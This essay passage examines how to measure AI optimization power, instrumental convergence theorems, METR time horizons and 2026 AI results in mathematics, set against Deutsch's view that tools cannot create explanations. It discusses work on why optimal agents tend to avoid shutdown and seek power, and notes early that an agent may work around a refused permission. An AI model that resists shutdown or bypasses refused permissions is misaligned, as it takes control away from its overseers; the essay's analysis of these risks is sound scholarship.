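A coding agent has all four parts, though nobody built them separately. The instruction and the trained disposition supply the criterion. What the network learned about code lets it predict what a change will do. It searches by writing out possible fixes and trying them in turn, and the error messages are the feedback. Whether the test passes doesn't depend on whether the network understands the software in Deutsch's sense. A network that can't find the fix in one attempt may find it in ten, because it sees the result of each attempt. The same persistence can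 lead an agent to work around a deliberate obstacle, such as a refused permission, unless its disposition to stop is stronger than its disposition to finish.

### Measuring optimization in bits

One can also ask how strongly a process optimizes without asking what kind of thing it is. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed a way to do this, and he developed it six weeks later in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Take all the possible outcomes and rank them by the preferences of the process. Count the ones that are at least as good as the outcome it achieved. If there are *N* outcomes in total and *M* of them are at least that good, the optimization power in bits is

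log₂(*N* / *M*)

If a system reaches one of the best 1,000 outcomes out of a billion, *N* / *M* is a million, and the answer is about 20 bits. A random choice would do as well about once in a million tries, which is about as likely as calling 20 coin flips correctly in a row. Each extra bit halves the number of outcomes that are good enough, so reaching one of the best 500 would be about 21 bits.

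Yudkowsky illustrates optimization with a Toyota Corolla, which has roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost every arrangement of those atoms is useless as a vehicle, so the engineers hit a tiny target, even though better cars are possible. He argues that discussing AI that could harm or help humanity on a global scale requires only the notion of a powerful optimization process. Someone may say that an AI is mechanical and so not really intelligent, but if its actions wipe out humanity, he writes, "you are still dead". He also accepts that an AI with little power to steer the future can't do much harm or good.

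The measure's main weakness is that it depends on how one counts and ranks the outcomes. Suppose a robot delivers a parcel inside a large building. If the floor is divided into a billion small squares, and 1,000 of them surround the right desk, a correct delivery is 20 bits. If outcomes are counted by room instead, and one room in 1,000 is right, the same delivery is 10 bits. If the customer accepts only one exact square, it is 30 bits. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the calculation needs both a ranking and a way of measuring the space of outcomes, and that nobody can do it exactly for most real problems.

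The choice of ranking can also make anything look like an optimizer. If the possible outcomes are divided finely enough, the exact place where a falling stone lands is extremely improbable, so someone who ranks that place highest will conclude that the stone optimizes superbly. Yudkowsky replies that we should attribute preferences to something only when doing so improves our predictions. A ranking inferred from part of the evidence should predict the rest better than a plain mechanical description would. A coin that always lands heads doesn't need preferences, because "it always lands heads" is enough to predict it. But someone playing against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would find it much easier to predict that it will win than to predict its moves.

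In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, one reader raised another problem by comparing two tasks, each with an output of ten million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may differ, so the only solutions are all ones or all zeros. Finding one counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization, but a few lines of code can do it. In the second, the digits must form a pleasant song when played as a music file. This task has vastly more solutions, so it scores fewer bits, yet it is far harder. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only because a person sees the short program at once, and that someone guessing blindly would find it the harder of the two. In his view, intelligence is *efficient* optimization, so a measure of it should also account for the resources a process uses.

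Another reader imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin won't land heads on its next flip. On this measure it can exert at most one bit of optimization, even if it vaporizes the coin and rebuilds the solar system to make sure. This is a good objection to using bits to measure danger, because bits count only success on the goal, and all the damage here comes from the means. A third comment pointed out that a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous bank account gains more optimization power than Einstein. This is a problem for a measure of intelligence, but much less of one for an argument about power, because an unintelligent person with a lot of money can do more damage than a genius without it.

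### A chess engine, natural selection and a wolf

The four parts are easy to see in a chess engine. The criterion is winning, or an estimate of the chance of winning. The model is the rules of the game, which predict the result of any move perfectly. The engine searches through moves and replies, plays the best move it finds, and starts again after its opponent moves. If every position offered 32 legal moves, only one of them best, then finding the best move would take 5 bits of optimization, and finding it 40 times in a row would take 200. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) cite the leading chess programs as evidence that a machine can pursue goals intelligently without being conscious.

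Deutsch accepts that a machine can optimize competently in chess without being a person, but he thinks the example has limits. When Patel asked him in an interview whether a program trained on financial history could make its owner a trillion dollars, Deutsch said that a neural network might work out winning play in chess but not in the economy, where most value comes from new ideas, such as the idea that people would want smartphones. He made an exception for a "dumb arbitrage machine", which profits from price differences by making more complicated trades than anyone else attempts. He thinks it could make a fortune, though he credits the person who thought of how to search for the trades. That may be fair to the inventor, but money made from other people's ideas buys as much as any other money, so the exception matters for how much power such a machine could gain.

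Natural selection has no model. Its criterion is implicit, since organisms that leave more descendants become more common. It searches by random mutation, and its feedback is which organisms survive and reproduce. Yudkowsky says its power comes from accumulating the chance changes that help. Suppose a useful trait requires getting 20 independent yes-or-no features right. If only the complete set helps, random guessing takes about a million tries on average. If each correct feature helps on its own and selection keeps it, each takes about two tries, or 40 in all when they arise one after another. The target is 20 bits in both cases, so the difference in search time comes from whether partial success is rewarded.

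Deutsch says evolution creates knowledge, though not explanations, and he told Patel that a wolf's genes contain a vast amount of it. So he accepts that a process without a mind or foresight can produce very sophisticated solutions. The process is wasteful, and Yudkowsky calls it stupid by human standards because engineers use far less time and material. Evolution also doesn't always optimize. If one variant of a gene outcompetes a second, the second outcompetes a third, and the third outcompetes the first, the population cycles among them, and no ranking of the variants describes where it is heading.

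A wolf, itself a product of natural selection, acts in seconds, and its inherited program copes with forests it has never seen. Deutsch adds that a wolf may abandon its rabbit if it meets a possible mate, so the program can switch between goals though the wolf doesn't choose its goals in his sense. He illustrates the limits of such programs with a dog stuck in a bush, which can only shake itself until it comes free because it has no concept of making matters temporarily worse to escape. He thinks a dog's genes could easily include this trick if its ancestors had often needed it.

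A chess engine often makes matters temporarily worse. It gives up its queen to force checkmate four moves later, because its search looks past the loss. The dog's limit therefore doesn't apply to everything short of a person. But the engine looks ahead only on a board, and the wolf copes with the open world using behaviour largely fixed by its genes. A language model in a loop with tools can look ahead to some extent, act among real files and websites, and change its plan within minutes. It doesn't have to become a person to combine these abilities, though how far it can go beyond what people have already worked out is a separate question.

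### Why different goals favour the same means

Competence raises a further worry when the same intermediate steps are useful for many different goals, which Bostrom and others call instrumental convergence. For example, suppose a system can go left, which leads only to being switched off, or right, which lets it choose among three other end states. If we don't know its preferences and treat every ranking of the four end states as equally likely, the switched-off state ranks first in a quarter of cases. In the other three quarters, the system does best by going right, although none of these preferences includes a wish to survive.

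Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turn this idea into theorems. They work with reward functions, which assign a number to every state the system could be in, and optimal policies, the rules of action that collect the most reward. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by how well the system could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the best of *n* end states is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average. In the small example, the left action leads to a position worth 1/2 and the right action to one worth 3/4.

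Their main results don't require every preference to be equally likely. Take any four different rewards and rearrange them among the four end states in all 24 possible ways. The highest reward falls on the switched-off state in 6 of the arrangements and on one of the other states in 18. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Roughly, if one action opens up every option another action does, apart from relabelling, and some extra ones, then for any reward function at least as many rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second. Since a system can't leave the switched-off state, they conclude that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. They give the example of Pac-Man, in which a player who runs into a ghost loses thousands of possible futures, so most scoring rules favour staying alive, even rules very different from the real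 game's.

Gaining more power isn't always optimal, even in their framework. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for two-thirds of reward functions. This can happen when the state with more power gives access to more end states but lies on a longer route to the ones most likely to have the highest reward.

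Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that their theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments, whereas real systems rarely learn optimal behaviour or see everything relevant to their task. They also note that AI designers try to specify good rewards, so real reward functions aren't arbitrary. The paper's step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources at other agents' expense is a conjecture, and they write that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others.

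### What survives Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs much more than these theorems provide. He separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Certain things, such as money or options, would help an agent achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- They are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

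He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The theorems mostly concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. In them, power means only being in a good position to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and an agent trying to save the whales would seek it too.

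His most effective objection is to the counting argument. He imagines replacing the single switched-off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has ten end states in the small example, a system with random preferences over the 13 states prefers Dreamland 10 times in 13, or about 77% of the time. If the counting argument is sound, designers can therefore make a system harmless by adding more dream states. One could reply that a sensible agent would treat the dream states as much the same as being off, but then counting states doesn't show that the system would avoid shutdown either.

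He also points out that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Suppose it could help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most rearrangements of the true moral ranking favour something other than helping, but nobody concludes that a moderately decent agent is likely to harm her. To draw that conclusion about AI, one would need to show that designers could easily end up with something like a random rearrangement of the reward they intended. Thorstad thinks the theorems assume this by assuming so little about designers. He cites results by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who finds that such weak assumptions support only a few tendencies, such as preserving one's options and current goals and leaving less to chance. Gallow adds that disempowering humans might even close off options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with.

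These objections are strong against any attempt to derive a probability of catastrophe from the theorems. They don't refute the first claim on the list, which doesn't depend on random preferences. As with the imaginary chess program whose model includes its own power switch, knowing a system's one criterion is enough to see that staying switched on helps to meet it. Whether such a system would resist being switched off depends partly on how much weight its score gives to letting people intervene.

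An older model, which Thorstad also criticizes, shows the same dependence. In a 2015 paper, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares imagined an agent that moves resources between regions of the universe to maximize its total score. If nothing in a region affects its score, the agent takes that region's resources whenever this brings a net gain. If the region does affect its score, but the most it could lose there is 10 points, it will still take the resources for a gain of more than 10 elsewhere. Thorstad calls the first result plausible but unsurprising, comparing it to his own treatment of coffee beans. He says the designers could simply give the human region a large weight. That would be easy in the model, but a system with a trained disposition has no single number to set. Thorstad's better point is that such systems already reproduce many human moral judgments, so their designers aren't starting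 from random values. Theorems about arbitrary rewards can't establish what dispositions these systems have, so that has to be tested by experiment.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that instrumental convergence contains an important kernel of truth, but does not defend the whole argument for catastrophe. It also argues that the idea is more likely to predict behaviour when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A plausible reason is that an agent that could gain only a little power at someone's expense risks retaliation and lost cooperation, while one that could gain nearly all of it would have much less to fear from either. Instrumental convergence would then be a weaker guide to current systems than to the ones people fear.

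### How researchers measure competence now

Nobody calculates bits for an agent that repairs software. The best-known current measure of what such agents can do is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task a system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR's chart put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

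Suppose, as a simplification, that a task is a chain of steps and that at each step the system has the same small chance of making a mistake it can't recover from. To finish a 100-step task half the time, it must keep that chance to about 0.7% a step, and for a 200-step task, to about 0.35%. Under this assumption, doubling the horizon (the length of task the system finishes half the time) means halving the rate of uncorrected mistakes. A system can do that by making fewer mistakes or by noticing and correcting more of them. In METR's January table, the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time, including those from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, are closer to four months.

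The horizon is good evidence about planning and execution, because long tasks demand both, but it is much weaker evidence about power over people. The tasks have clear goals and results that METR can score, and nobody is trying to stop the system. A system might have a horizon of many days and still lose to a determined opponent, or it might beat people through speed or numbers that the measure doesn't capture. The horizon also doesn't show whether a system created an explanation, which is the ability Deutsch cares about.

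METR is also running out of tasks long enough to measure the strongest systems, so its figures for them are now little more than lower bounds. It evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June it described its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

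## Whether systems that are not persons can find new solutions

An agent that keeps working for many hours may still fail if a problem needs an idea that nobody prepared it for. Deutsch's strongest argument that there is a limit to what tools can do starts from this possibility. In the dialogue with Pinker that Walker published, Deutsch imagines asking someone in 1900 what knowledge would let people generate as much electricity as they wanted in 2000. Physicists had just discovered radioactivity and knew that it involved a lot of energy, but nobody would have named the uranium atom as the answer. A machine designed that year with no way of considering uranium could not have come up with nuclear power.

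Deutsch thinks that, whatever the kind of knowledge, anyone who lists in advance the ideas a machine might need will leave some out, and eventually a solution will depend on one of those. He points out that the knowledge needed to win the Second World War included pure mathematics and crossword solving. He thinks a limited machine couldn't even keep making small advances, because these always reach a dead end. He argues the same about values. A creative machine in 1900 would have had to choose between steam, electrochemistry and solar power, and if it couldn't change the values that guided the choice, it would have got stuck once it had exhausted them.

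The argument about ideas holds for the machine he describes, because no amount of searching will find an answer that the machine can't represent. But a system that isn't a person doesn't necessarily have this boundary. A language model can write any sentence, including one about uranium. Its limits depend on which ideas it is likely to reach, and better training or a longer search might extend them.

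The argument about values is weaker. Suppose a machine has the fixed aim of producing the most electricity for the least money, and it divides its research budget by expected return. In 1900 it spends most of the budget on steam. If an experiment shows that a gram of uranium can release far more energy than a gram of coal, the machine moves money to uranium. It has changed its view of which research is worth doing without changing its final goal. Deutsch needs cases where progress requires giving up the goal itself. There may be some, since an alchemist who cared only about gold might never have reached chemistry, but his example of electricity isn't one of them.

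Pinker objected that the space of possible solutions is too vast to explore without limits, and Deutsch replied that he wasn't sure letting a machine explore freely would work better than confining it to a predetermined set of ideas.

Whether the evidence is relevant depends on what counts as a new solution. Producing something new is easy, as Deutsch's remark about the calculator showed, but solving a problem that capable people have failed to solve is much harder. A system can solve a problem without creating an explanation, which in Deutsch's sense means guessing why something is so and correcting the guess through criticism. For example, a machine that opens a safe by trying every combination solves the owner's problem without explaining anything about safes. Mathematical proofs are harder to classify, because a proof gives reasons why a theorem is true, even when few people can follow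 them.

### The unit distance conjecture

The clearest test so far comes from a problem the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. He asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you put *n* points on a flat surface. In Devlin's example from *AI solves an 80 year-old Erdős problem*, nine points make 8 such pairs when placed in a row and 12 in a three-by-three grid. For large *n*, a row gives about *n* pairs and a square grid about 2*n*.

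Erdős found that a finer grid gives more pairs of points one unit apart. In a grid of points with whole-number coordinates, a point has four neighbours at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, because 3² + 4² equals 5². Shrinking the grid by a factor of five therefore gives each point far from the edge 12 neighbours one unit away, so *n* points form about 6*n* pairs. With more points, one can choose a distance at which most points have even more neighbours. Erdős showed that the number of pairs can grow like *n* to the power 1 + *c*/log log *n*, where *c* is a constant. The term *c*/log log *n* shrinks towards zero very slowly as *n* increases.

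Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, meaning that the exponent could not stay above 1 by a fixed amount. In 1984 Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter proved that it can't exceed 4/3, and nobody had substantially narrowed the gap since. Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982, and later $500.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model proved that, for some fixed δ greater than zero, there are infinitely many values of *n* for which some arrangement of *n* points has at least *n* to the power 1 + δ unit distances. OpenAI said it was testing the model, a general-purpose reasoning model, on a collection of Erdős problems and had not trained it specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) write in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*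 that the model generated the mathematics in one shot, and that people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The proof starts by treating each point of Erdős's grid as a number *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. A point's 12 neighbours at distance 5 differ from it by numbers such as 3 + 4*i*. Shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 turns 3 + 4*i* into (3 + 4*i*)/5, which has length 1. An arrangement with many unit distances therefore needs many numbers of length 1.

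Algebraic number theory studies number systems that extend the whole numbers. One can picture a number in such a system as a point in a space with several dimensions, with more dimensions for systems of higher degree. The model's construction takes the points in a box in this space and flattens them onto the plane by keeping one coordinate. In the systems it used, a number with length 1 in one coordinate has length 1 in all of them, so the flattening preserves unit distances.

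An example with made-up numbers shows why raising the degree helps. Suppose that a system with *f* coordinates has 100ᶠ points in its box, and that each point has about 2ᶠ others at distance 1. Ignoring a factor of two, that makes 200ᶠ pairs. The number of pairs is then the number of points raised to the power log 200 / log 100, or about 1.15, however large *f* becomes. In Erdős's grid, the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed power of the number of points, so the exponent falls towards 1.

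For this to work, the degree of the systems must keep increasing without the points becoming too sparse, and the systems must contain enough numbers of length 1. Mathematicians already had tools for both. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich provides infinite towers of suitable systems, and Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a counting argument similar to the one that produces the numbers of length 1. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had shown how to control the way primes factorize in such towers, in a stronger form than the model used. Other researchers had applied the towers to error-correcting codes and sphere packing. According to Alon and colleagues, letting the degree grow without limit was a new element of the model's argument.

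People had a good reason for missing this step. The mathematician Will Sawin explains that the natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to pick one number system and let the points spread further out. This gives Erdős's bound for every system, so nothing suggests that a sequence of systems would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of increasing the degree, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

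The towers came from a subject where few people would have looked for an answer to the unit distance problem, much as few would have looked to uranium for electricity. But the properties of the towers were already in the mathematical literature, whereas physicists in 1900 had hardly begun to explore those of uranium and had to learn them by experiment.

People soon improved the proof. Sawin saw that it could use a single prime number where the model had used many, and the companion paper's version takes only a few pages. The model's proof gave no value for δ. The simplified version gives about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is so small that *n* would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits for *n* to the power δ to reach 2. Sawin then found a construction with δ of about 0.014. Senger (2026) notes in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* that a gap remains between this and the upper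 bound, which has an exponent of 4/3.

There is little doubt that the proof is correct. Mathematicians have checked it, and *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a formal version in 14,831 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. That version and a separate formal version about twice as long both take two earlier theorems as given.

### What the mathematicians made of it

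Reactions from the mathematicians who wrote the companion paper ranged from delight to caution. Arul Shankar called the argument "a very 'human' proof", though an extremely ingenious one, and concluded that current models can have original ideas and carry them out. In its recorded reasoning, the model ran quickly through a vast range of ideas, mostly attempts to build a counterexample, and then worked quite methodically towards the proof once it reached the crucial idea. Daniel Litt, who checked the proof for OpenAI, said it was the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself and not only as a sign of future progress.

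Litt also gave two reasons why a famous problem might have a fairly short solution that everyone missed. The people working on it may have settled on a wrong belief, or the solution may need ideas from a field they don't know. Both seem to apply here, since most experts believed Erdős. Litt also observed that human mathematicians choose a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply, whereas the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them.

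Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if a group as expert as the one that wrote the companion paper had looked for a counterexample a month earlier, and had spent about as long on it as that group spent on the model's proof, they would have found one. But nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a group. She also warned that the announcement doesn't show all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong, and she criticized the model's paper for failing to cite closely related work. If she is right about the counterexample, experts could have solved the problem too, which makes the model's achievement a little smaller. Even so, I think Noga Alon was fair to reply that many excellent researchers had tried and the model succeeded.

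Timothy Gowers at first thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening adjusting his view of the world, then was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it. He thought a proof would have needed a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer trying many constructions and getting lucky with one. He added that he wasn't claiming this had happened.

Gowers suggested measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, one hint is to look for a counterexample. This counts as one bit because there are two options, though he thinks it should count for more because almost nobody expected the conjecture to be false. Another hint, from Sawin, is to try a sequence of number systems of increasing degree. An expert can do without a hint of *k* bits by trying all 2ᵏ possibilities, so replacing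 20 bits of hints takes about a million attempts, but replacing 60 bits takes about a billion billion. Gowers guesses that the hints needed for the unit distance problem are fairly short. He thinks Guth and Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem, about how many *different* distances *n* points must have, would need many more.

On this account, AI has an advantage on problems whose solutions are surprising but short, because it knows the whole literature and can spend time on unlikely ideas. Gowers calls this speculation, and he doesn't expect AI to stay limited to such problems. He bets that it will soon solve many problems that people can't dismiss as easier than expected.

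David Bessis, a mathematician who now writes about science, thinks the way people count such successes rests on a misconception of mathematics as churning out theorems from rules (Physics World, *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics*, 2026). He also thinks that checking proofs in Lean may reduce what mathematicians gain from them, because people can't always read the formal versions. His view is close to Deutsch's distinction between an output and an explanation, and it fits some AI mathematics well. Bloom complains about papers of 100 to 200 pages that AI has written and checked and that no human will ever read (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*).

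The objection fits the unit distance proof less well, because people read it, simplified it and built on it. Quanta Magazine reports that four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another well-known Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. When asked whether the proof teaches us anything new about the problem, Bloom gave "a moderated yes", because it shows that number theory is more useful for such questions than anyone suspected but introduces no powerful new geometric tools.

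The Intrinsic Perspective's *Dumbo Could Already Fly* questions how much the announcement showed about OpenAI's new model. It reports that the mathematician Xiao Ma got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result by telling it that a disproof was known, asking for a few profound ideas and then asking it to expand one of them. The essay argues that companies should test whether older models can make the same discoveries before presenting them as evidence of progress. That is a good criticism of the publicity, but it doesn't support Deutsch's position. If a program already on sale could find the proof after a small hint, the ability is more common than the announcement implied.

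More results followed the one in May. Alberto, who writes a newsletter about AI, recounts that in July GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model, proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for about 50 years. *Beyond the Library* includes a Lean version of the proof. Also in July, Anthropic's Fable disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, and the mathematician Terence Tao thought it highly unlikely that the model had found its counterexample by brute force.

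### How often such systems succeed

A single counterexample refutes a claim that something is impossible, so Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls the 2026 results an existence proof. Measuring how reliable the systems are also requires counting their failures. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* describes a test designed to do that. From 652 open problems on his website, Bloom chose 68 for their interest and difficulty. To solve one, a system must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, so nobody has to judge whether an argument is convincing.

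Each of five AI systems got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%). Its total budget was $20,400, so each solution cost at most about $10,000. Epoch AI reports that 17 of the 68 have since been solved, with or without AI. In May, Google DeepMind's agent had a similar success rate on problems nobody had selected for difficulty, solving 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars per problem.

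These rates are low, but any success is remarkable because the problems had been open for decades. At these rates, the systems will probably fail on any particular problem but have a good chance of solving one or two of the 68.

Companies' own announcements are less useful for this purpose. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results by an internal version of Astra, and Quanta Magazine reports that they included solutions to three more Erdős problems. Alberto quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000, which covers only the problems the model solved. Noam Brown, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the company had also tried other major problems without success, so the ten results don't show how often the model fails.

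Results outside mathematics give Deutsch more support. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models take on, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model learned from. Because the papers weren't public, the agents couldn't look up the answers. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to computers for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for a conference.

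The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents did all the engineering without human help, apart from one bug in the software that ran them, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors. But they tested these hypotheses on small datasets, dropped the ambitious ones within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again. One agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration and stopped after five. Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success.

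The agents also made poor use of criticism. Their AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts and raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they needed to rethink the research. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

This looks much like the dead end that Deutsch predicts, since on his account thinking is guessing and then correcting the guess. But Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and each reviewer had already answered the question in a different way. The original researchers had also spent months on their questions, while the agents had six days. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so the problem wasn't peculiar to one model. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves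 about whether the agents lacked creativity, had poor judgment or settled on a conclusion too early.

One likely reason for the contrast with mathematics is that a proof is either valid or not. Developers can reward a model for correct answers during training, and the model has a fairly clear standard for checking each step of a proof. In open-ended research, part of the task is deciding what would count as a good answer. Results so far suggest that current systems find new solutions much more easily when someone else has already decided this.

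### How the critics have responded

When Gowers posted news of the May result on social media, Deutsch commented only "Amazing". Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and thinks that AI is quite likely to cause a catastrophe, read the comment out two days later in *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You, AI is a Math Genius*. Shapira had publicly asked Deutsch whether the proof was new knowledge, and Deutsch had not replied. Another user had asked whether it changed Deutsch's philosophical view of AI models. The comment is weak evidence of that view, since one can be amazed by what a telescope reveals without thinking that the telescope understands it.

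Shapira had earlier debated Brett Hall, who made the videos against *AI 2027*, about whether AI creates new knowledge. By Shapira's account, Hall argued that it does not. Shapira thinks the proof refutes Hall, because the model combined ideas in a way that people hadn't thought of. Shapira is not neutral, and he admitted during the broadcast that he hadn't looked deeply into the mathematics. But if a correct proof of something nobody knew counts as knowledge, Hall's claim as Shapira reports it is now false.

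Hall's claim is also stronger than Deutsch's theory requires. Deutsch accepts that evolution creates knowledge without a mind, so he could grant that the model did too and still deny that it explained anything. That denial would be hard to maintain for this proof, which mathematicians read, understood and used to learn why the conjecture fails. He would have to say that the explanation arose when they understood the proof, or that the proof's ideas belonged to the number theorists whose work the model used.

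Deutsch's exchange with Sam Altman, reported by The Decoder, suggests a different answer. Deutsch had agreed that a model could convince him by solving quantum gravity and explaining itself, but the choice of problem matters to him as much as the solution. He said that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations rather than turning prompts into output. He also argued that nobody can test for AGI the way one tests software.

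The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture met only part of this standard. It solved the problem and left a long record of how, but OpenAI had chosen the list of problems. Someone could easily ask a language model to choose a problem from a list and justify its choice, and it would produce a plausible justification. Deutsch would presumably want to know whether the stated reasons were the real ones. That is reasonable, though people's accounts of why they chose a problem aren't always reliable either.

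### Which claims the evidence can refute

Deutsch and those who agree with him could be making any of several claims, and the 2026 results affect them differently.

- **Only a person can solve a problem that capable people have tried and failed to solve.** The unit distance proof refutes this, unless the model that found it is a person. Deutsch could hardly say so, since he regards language models as nothing like an AGI.

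- **A system that isn't a person can only combine ideas people already have.** The proof is consistent with this, because its main tools were in the literature. But the limit is much looser than it sounds. Thousands of specialists each know a small part of the literature, and a system that knows nearly all of it can find combinations that none of them would try. Much good human mathematics also consists of new combinations.

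- **Such a system can't build a new theory.** This claim has survived so far. Brown said in August that Astra wasn't building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures, as Alberto reports. François Charton, an engineer at the AI mathematics company AxiomMath, told Physics World in May that theory building was "completely out of reach right now". Neither has an obvious motive to belittle AI. But both were describing the state of the technology and not a limit in principle, and Gowers guesses that AI will soon reach a high level at building theories too. If it does, this claim will also be false.

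- **Such a system will eventually reach a dead end.** No list of successes can refute this, because the dead end may always lie further on. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did get stuck, but stronger models may not get stuck in the same places. A version that named a kind of problem and a date would be open to test.

- **Whatever such a system produces isn't an explanation, because only a person can create one.** If this is part of what "explanation" means, no proof or discovery could count against it. Deutsch's answer to Altman suggests that he doesn't hold the claim in quite this form, since he named a result that would change his mind about a machine. A critic who does hold it can accept everything the systems have done in 2026, and everything they do next, without giving up the distinction between persons and tools. Whether a claim that no result could refute can guide decisions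 about safety is a further question.

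## Whether catastrophe requires new solutions

Suppose the critics are right that a system that isn't a person can never create an explanation, however many conjectures it settles. To conclude that people are safe from it, they would also have to claim that creative people could always stop it by thinking of things it can't.

Deutsch's view of history supports this claim. In his interview with Patel, he said that people have become safer throughout the history of civilization. Plagues once killed a third or a half of the population and might have killed everyone. A ten-kilometre asteroid heading for Earth would have ended the human race at almost any time in the past two million years, but now, he said, it would "just mean higher taxation". Bostrom has compared inventing technologies to drawing balls from a jar in which a black ball means the end of civilization. Deutsch answered that every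 white ball drawn reduces the number of black ones, presumably because new knowledge also protects people. He doesn't call this a law of nature, and he accepts that people could destroy themselves by making enough wrong choices.

Creativity can protect people from a powerful tool only if three assumptions hold. First, causing harm on a vast scale must require knowledge that nobody could have foreseen, since otherwise the tool can use what people already know. Second, the defenders must notice the danger in time. Third, they must be able to put their new ideas into practice before the harm has spread too far.

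### Pandemics

Viruses provide a fairly direct test. A virus has no mind and improves only through natural selection, while the people fighting it can use all of medical science. The number of people who die before a remedy reaches them roughly measures how well creativity protects them.

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and researchers at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design within two days. Decades of earlier research allowed them to work that fast. Trials, manufacturing and approval took the rest of the year, and Britain began vaccinating the public on 8 December with a different vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech. The World Health Organization later estimated that the pandemic had caused more than four million deaths in 2020, directly or indirectly, and about ten million in 2021, when effective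 vaccines existed but had not reached most of the world.

A simple formula shows why a quick idea didn't help more. Let *T* be the time the defenders need to notice a threat, devise a remedy and deploy it. If the harm doubles every *d* days, then during that time it grows by a factor of

2^(*T*/*d*)

Suppose infections double every five days, and the defenders take 10 days to notice, 2 to devise a remedy and 38 to deploy it. Infections then grow by a factor of about 1,000. If the defenders were creative enough to devise the remedy instantly, the factor would still be nearly 800. If they halved the deployment time instead, it would be about 70. Real epidemics slow down as people change their behaviour or become immune, so this calculation describes only the early stage.

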